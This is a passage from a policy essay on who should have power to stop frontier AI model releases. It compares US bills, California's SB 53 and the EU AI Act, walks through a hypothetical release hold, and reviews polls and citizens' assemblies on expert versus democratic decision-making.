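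The FRONTIER Act would also forbid anyone in the federal government, including the president, to use any other process to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to address the problem of private routes, but whether the ban applies depends on the reason the official gives. Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the Fable order by the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the model. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. The Center for American Progress would close that gap by requiring disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used", including restrictions on open-weight models.

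The think tank also suggested a congressional override, which is in neither bill and would be difficult to write. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision by a simple vote of one or both houses. It must pass a law, which the president can veto, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to lift a president's restriction. The British approach avoids this problem because the order expires unless the legislature approves it. Congress could write a similar rule that ends a restriction after a fixed time unless a new law extends it.

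### California, Brussels and what is already law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish their own safety practices and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let state officials stop a release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. That reasoning is sound for slow-moving risks, but the law leaves California dependent on the federal government or the developer if a model has to be taken offline immediately.

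Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has no expiry date and does not require a vote by the European Parliament, so the main check is the EU's courts.

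The AI Office also needs to know when something has gone wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages. It attributes such gaps partly to uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers.

| | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | For how long | Court review | Status in early December 2026 |
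|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Normally only after a final order | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident outside testing | No limit | Available at once | In House committee |
| Center for American Progress | The executive | For Congress to define | Temporary | Yes, perhaps with a congressional override | Proposal |
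| SB 53 | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | In force |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | No fixed limit | EU courts | In force |

Both American bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants his passed before then. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, so that bill is bipartisan too, but its sponsors are still working out how it should treat state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, including the duties in SB 53. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed.

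If Congress does nothing, the voluntary review under the June executive order could still become a requirement. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes a precedent, the cybersecurity framework that NIST published as voluntary guidance in 2014. Three years later a president ordered federal agencies to use it, and the budget office could cut the technology budgets of agencies that used it poorly. Contractors then adopted it too, while most private companies remained free to ignore it. AI developers want government contracts, so the same method could work on them. But it would give the executive more power without the legislature having set a limit, which is the part of the mixed arrangement that was missing in 2026.

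### One urgent release, day by day

Suppose Congress has passed a law on models that can break into well-defended networks. A developer may put such a model on general sale only if its safeguards withstand 200 hours of attack by independent experts, and unclear results count against release. The numbers and deadlines in this example are invented. A company plans to launch a model in ten days, and hospitals badly want it because criminals are exploiting a software flaw that the model can repair.

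| Day | Who acts | What happens | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of the testing body | Signs a finding that attackers broke the safeguards after 60 hours | Nothing yet |
| 1 | Commerce Secretary | Orders a hold on general release, but lets vetted hospitals use the model | That a hold exists, and who signed it |
| 3 | Commerce Secretary | Sends the order and the full finding to Congress | The reasons, without the method of attack |
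| 7 | A hearing officer from outside the department | Hears the developer, which has seen the evidence | The result |
| 14 | A federal court | Decides whether the order follows from the law and the evidence | The judgment, with any secret parts removed |
| 30 | Nobody | The hold expires, unless the secretary renews it on a new finding | The new finding, if there is one |
| 90 | Congress | The hold ends for good, unless Congress has passed a law extending it | The vote |

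The hold would end early if the developer repaired its safeguards and they lasted the 200 hours. Most holds would probably end that way, as the Fable shutdown did once Anthropic had a new classifier.

Suppose that on day 5 the president decides that the whole country needs the model, regardless of what the testers found. The president could lift the hold, but would have to publish the order next to the testers' finding and accept responsibility in writing, as an Australian government would. The order would take effect 72 hours later, giving Congress and the press time to object. For an open-weight model, the law might reasonably require a vote in Congress before any such override.

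The secretary could also use the override to hold a model that the testers had passed, but would have to publish the testers' finding and the reasons for rejecting it. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's tests is right, this rule would have required Lutnick to say openly in June that he was overruling his own department's testers. He might have had a good reason, such as intelligence the testers had not seen, but Congress could have asked him to explain it.

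Vetted access is the weakest part of the scheme. Giving some hospitals access reduces the harm of a mistaken hold, but somebody has to choose them, which could restart the summer 2026 dispute over customer lists. It would help to publish the selection criteria in advance and let hospitals appeal if officials exclude them.

### When the evidence is secret

Review has little value if the reviewers cannot see why officials acted. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute asks how the public could know that models are safe when the government publishes neither what it tests nor the results, and whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. In a later article, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londoño warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and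 puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

Secrecy need not apply equally to everyone, which partly answers this objection. Judges and members of the relevant committees can read classified evidence in private. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to describe and justify anything removed from a published order. It would also give the developer all the information behind a provisional order at its hearing, which is far more than Anthropic got in June. A pass mark such as 200 hours can be made public even if the attacks are kept secret, whereas the NSA's benchmarks under the June executive order are classified.

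This reply works better for the developer than for the public. The bill would exempt verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests, so outsiders would depend on summaries. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. The appeal judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in September asked only whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. A secret test that measured the wrong thing could therefore pass every stage of review.

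### When there is no time to deliberate

The example's timeline, in which the release reached a court after two weeks, is optimistic. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge issued a temporary ruling about three weeks after Hegseth's designation but took nearly six months to reach a final decision. At the pace of spring 2026, competitors would release about three new models during a 45-day provisional order.

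The best reply is that legislators can do most of the deliberating before an emergency. Congress would spend months arguing about the 200 hours and the burden of proof, and officials would only have to apply the result on day 1. For much the same reason, Tucker asks legislatures to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. The hold then gives reviewers time, and it is usually easier to undo than a release.

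But temporary powers can become permanent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary could renew a final order every 90 days for years, as long as each renewal came with a new finding. A final expiry date that only a new law can extend would prevent that. Members of Congress may prefer to avoid voting on an extension, though, and a hold on a dangerous model would then lapse, which is a drawback of copying the British clause. It would be safest to pair the expiry date with a guaranteed vote, so that no committee could let the deadline pass without one.

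### Who takes the blame

Dividing a decision also makes it easier for each party to avoid blame. After a disaster, legislators could say the testers misapplied the law, the testers could say the law set the wrong limit, and the secretary could say everyone followed the procedure. Similarly, after the 737 MAX crashes, a House committee condemned the FAA's weak oversight of a delegation system that Congress itself had expanded.

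The FRONTIER Act avoids this by giving the final decision to the Commerce Secretary alone. The secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. Voters would know whose decision it was. But the secretary would also appoint the under secretary, and the section on emergency orders would not require anyone to publish the under secretary's advice. Because the under secretary could neither block the decision nor object in public, the duty to consult would not make it harder for the secretary to override expert advice.

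It would be better to make one person or institution accountable for each decision. Congress would answer for the limit, the head of the testing body for the finding, and the secretary or president for any departure from it. For the testers, this would resemble Patten's operational responsibility. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would fit this pattern badly, because victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence.

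Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody acts. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary ignored the warning, the bill's emergency section would not require the secretary to explain why. Congress could fix this with a short amendment requiring the secretary to give a signed answer to every warning within a few days, even when the secretary decides not to act.

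## What the public accepts, and whether citizens should decide directly

A politician who must sign a public order to overrule experts will hesitate only if voters mind. Voters' reaction depends partly on who they want to decide, and partly on whose decision they would accept if they disliked the result. These can differ; a hospital manager, for example, might want elected officials to decide which AI models go on sale, but accept a refusal more readily from a testing body than from a minister.

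### Whom people want to decide

For decades, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked people how good it would be to have "experts, not government, make decisions" according to what they think best for the country. In a 2016 LSE article, the political scientists Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella reported that more than 80 per cent of people in Poland and Romania liked the idea, and so did over half of Americans. In Cyprus, support had risen from under 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent.

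Taken literally, these majorities support guardianship, though respondents rate each system of government separately and can approve of both expert rule and democracy. The wording also does not specify which experts would decide, what they would decide, or whether anyone could overrule them. Bertsou and Pastorella accept that respondents may have different things in mind.

In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) surveyed nine European democracies to test the British politician Michael Gove's claim, made during the Brexit campaign, that people had had enough of experts. They measured belief in expertise, preference for rule by an elite, and dislike of party politics. These attitudes were widespread and distinct from populist ones, although the two overlapped.

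Much of the overlap is distrust of parties. *Why do people like technocrats?* explains that voters with these attitudes think politicians seeking re-election give in to particular interests, and expect independent specialists to look after everyone. If so, people may like experts largely because they are removed from politics and lobbying. An AI agency that seemed close to the industry would lose that advantage, and the developers' own specialists may never have had it. When people in 15 European countries chose between possible ministers, they preferred university professors to experienced politicians almost everywhere, but opinions of business executives varied by country.

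In *Bring in the Experts?*, Bertsou also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary arrangements whose features vary at random. People most wanted independent experts to design policies and carry them out, and were less keen for experts to make the decisions themselves, which is close to the mixed arrangement.

Experts can also have a large role without making the final decision. Vittori and colleagues (2024) mention the group that Italy's economic development minister appointed in 2018 to draft a national AI strategy. They study whether people would rather have parliament, a referendum or experts make the final decision. For AI, this is a better question than whether people like experts in general.

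### Whose decision people accept

An earlier experiment in Italy comes closer to the second question. Vittori and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge policy proposals from different kinds of minister. Respondents were more supportive when the proposals came from technocratic ministers, meaning specialists from outside party politics. This effect was especially strong when a proposal conflicted with respondents' ideology, and disappeared when they already agreed with it.

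So an independent decision-maker may do most to win acceptance among the people who lose, who are the ones a government has to persuade. The vaccine experiments of 2020 fit this pattern, since a health agency's endorsement counted for more than President Trump's.

The Italian result applies only loosely to an AI regulator. A technocratic minister sits in a cabinet that parliament can dismiss, whereas an independent agency is designed so that politicians cannot easily dismiss its head. Survey respondents also lose nothing by disliking a proposal, while a developer refused a release could lose billions of dollars. Changing who decides can have only a limited effect on public acceptance, because people judge a decision-making process mainly by its results, as Vittori and colleagues note from earlier research.

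### Polls on who should control AI

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults about AI. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent each company. Respondents could choose more than one. When asked who should write the rules, 54 per cent chose the government, 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 16 per cent would let each company write its own.

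The answers therefore depend on which act the pollster names. Experts did best on testing, but neither question covered who should have the final say on a release.

Gallup also found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question presents a real trade-off, but its wording favours rules, because "capabilities" is abstract and nearly everyone wants their data to be secure. More people might have chosen speed if Gallup had described a hospital waiting for a model that could repair its network.

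*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88 per cent of people thought it important that "the government or regulators" could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is strong evidence against leaving the decision to developers alone. But because the survey grouped government and regulators together, the figure doesn't show whether people would prefer a minister or an independent agency to decide.

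Both surveys predate the White House's reviews of releases, which began in 2026. Americans who said in 2025 that they wanted "the government" to set rules did not necessarily want those rules to be unpublished.

### Support for police facial recognition

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a larger survey on a narrower subject, conducted online in January 2025 with 3,920 people in England and Wales from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Sixty-four per cent supported police use of the technology and 11 per cent opposed it, but only 14 per cent supported it strongly. Only a quarter had previously heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use.

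Their most common worry was misuse or hacking, which 68 per cent selected. Forty-nine per cent were concerned about false identification and 46 per cent about their lack of control over the data police collect. Only 20 per cent selected bias, although the survey was conducted before the laboratory tests that measured it were published.

Support for the technology depended heavily on trust in its users. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81 per cent were in favour, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all.

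The Home Office reports that 88 per cent of respondents found it acceptable to some extent to use live cameras to look for suspects. That figure combines the answers "always", "usually" and "sometimes", and leaves out "never" and "don't know". A fairer summary is that 24 per cent thought the practice always acceptable and 64 per cent thought it depended on the circumstances. For example, 81 per cent accepted cameras at airports but only 37 per cent accepted them on residential streets. Even among the 306 people who had said "never", 54 per cent accepted the cameras for finding murder suspects.

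If the cameras are acceptable only sometimes, somebody has to decide when. None of the survey questions the Home Office has published were about who should decide.

The government asked the public about authorisation, but its wording blurred the answer. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office asked whether people agreed that some uses need "more senior authorisation", which it said could mean a higher-ranking police officer or an independent body. People who trusted only senior police officers and people who trusted only outsiders could therefore both agree. A follow-up question asked when police should need an independent body's permission. Neither question offered a minister or an elected council as the approver. A separate question did give elected officials a role, asking whether the law should be flexible enough to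 cover new technologies or whether Parliament should consider each one.

People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the responses are not a substitute for a representative poll. The Home Office reported in November 2026 that the public supported a specific law but differed on how to design it.

Other surveys are slightly more relevant. One for the Information Commissioner's Office found that 91 per cent wanted the same rules for all police forces and 81 per cent wanted officers to review matches. The first result counts against letting each force write its own policy. The second supports human judgement over software, but does not show who should authorise the cameras.

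People can also remain comfortable with a technology while losing trust in those who use it. In January 2026, almost 80 per cent of 1,001 people in England and Wales were comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, according to Policing Insight. About 55 per cent trusted the police to use it responsibly. When the University of Reading asked the same questions across the UK in 2020, the figures were 79 and 63 per cent.

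At least one senior professional did not want to decide what was acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) quotes Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, as saying that this needed "to be a political decision informed by what the public want".

### Citizens chosen by lot

Poll respondents may have thought about a subject for only a minute, whereas a citizens' assembly gives a smaller group time to learn about it. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, question witnesses and discuss the issue before making recommendations. Dahl's proposed panels of a thousand people would have worked similarly. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended much more liberal laws. Their work informed the decision, but voters made it in 2018, approving the constitutional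 change by 66 per cent to 34.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues for using such processes on AI. It argues that a company or government has most reason to hand over a decision when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Its examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. A panel could decide, for instance, how much worse a hospital shutdown is than a month without a useful tool, which no test can measure.

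Their "Democracy Levels" framework grades how much power the authority gives up. Here it is applied to a developer's rules for releasing models:

| Level | What citizens do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Write the rules alone |
| L1 | Give advice | Decide whether to ask, what to ask and how to interpret the answer |
| L2 | Write rules that take effect by default | Amend or veto them, by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
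| L3 | Write binding rules | Choose when to convene a panel and on what subject |
| L4 | Write binding rules whenever a set condition occurs, such as a new level of ability | Set the condition beforehand |
| L5 | Also decide when and how to hold such processes | Nothing, within the agreed subject |

Most company trials have only given the public an advisory role. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a Community Forum on how AI chatbots should behave. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, put these forums at L1, low on their scale, because they only inform the company's policies and products. The participants did not decide whether Meta should release anything.

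Anthropic went slightly further the same year by training a research model on principles that a roughly representative group of Americans had proposed and rated. It later used one of those principles in a model it released. The exercise fell short of L2 because the company had not set a rule beforehand for accepting or rejecting the public's suggestions.

Meta has also given up real power to its Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts and is therefore at L4. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and it is closer to a panel of experts. The company's representative forum only advises.

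In 2012 Facebook users voted on changes to the site's policies, including one that would abolish such votes. About 670,000 people took part, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. The result would have bound the company only if 30 per cent of all users, or roughly 300 million people, had voted, so Facebook went ahead with the changes. Choosing participants by lottery avoids the problem of turnout, but a company that sets the conditions can keep control in other ways.

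### Expertise, speed and the agenda

Ordinary people cannot judge whether a model's safeguards will hold. Supporters of assemblies reply that members would not have to, because specialists would give evidence and members would decide what to do about it. Ovadya and colleagues would also have members hear from the people most affected and from powerful interests whose cooperation the decision needs. This works for questions about acceptable risk, but whoever picks the witnesses gains a lot of influence, and many of the best-informed witnesses work for developers. Classified evidence is a harder problem, since few governments would show it to a hundred people drawn at random.

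Speed matters more for AI than it did for Irish abortion law. At the pace of spring 2026, about ten new models would have come out during a five-month assembly. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes could be faster if somebody invested in better ones. A stronger answer, also in their framework, is for a panel to make a rule that binds for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark, and for officials to apply it to each release. An emergency would still need someone who can act the same day.

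Some advocates of democratic control of AI answer the fear that democracies would fall behind authoritarian rivals by arguing that such control demonstrates the values at stake in that competition. That may be true, but it wouldn't help much if democracies did fall behind.

The objection about the agenda is the most serious. Up to L3, the company or government chooses when to consult citizens and about what. A developer could hold a forum every year on how friendly its chatbot should be and never ask about hacking. L4 partly addresses this by tying the process to an event that the developer does not control. But the developer still picks the event, and could drop the whole commitment when it had a valuable model to release, for the reasons Kydland and Prescott gave. A statute would make that much harder, but it would bring the legislature back in.

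Voters cannot remove a citizens' assembly that gets something badly wrong, because it has already disbanded. If a legislature convenes the assembly and votes on its proposals, voters at least know whom to hold responsible. Ovadya and colleagues themselves warn against binding an organisation to a process that is not yet good enough.

### Acceptance and the right to decide

Public acceptance is good evidence that an arrangement will last. If developers and customers regard a refusal to authorise a deployment as fair, the government can enforce it more easily and the next government has less reason to reverse it. Acceptance is also some evidence of consent, which is part of why elected officials have a claim to decide.

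Acceptance in a survey is weak evidence of consent when people know little about what they are accepting, as was the case for most of the Home Office's respondents. It is also not delegation in Dahl's sense, because a majority does not keep the power to dismiss experts by telling a pollster it would like them to govern.

A majority can also accept a risk that falls mainly on other people. White respondents were more likely than others to support police facial recognition, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Black people also face more false matches at some settings, and 64 per cent support nationally does not show that this unequal risk is fair.

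A government can also manufacture some acceptance. If the Italian experiment's findings hold, ministers could get more people to accept an unpopular release by having a respected professor announce it. That would not make the model any less dangerous or give the professor a better claim to decide.
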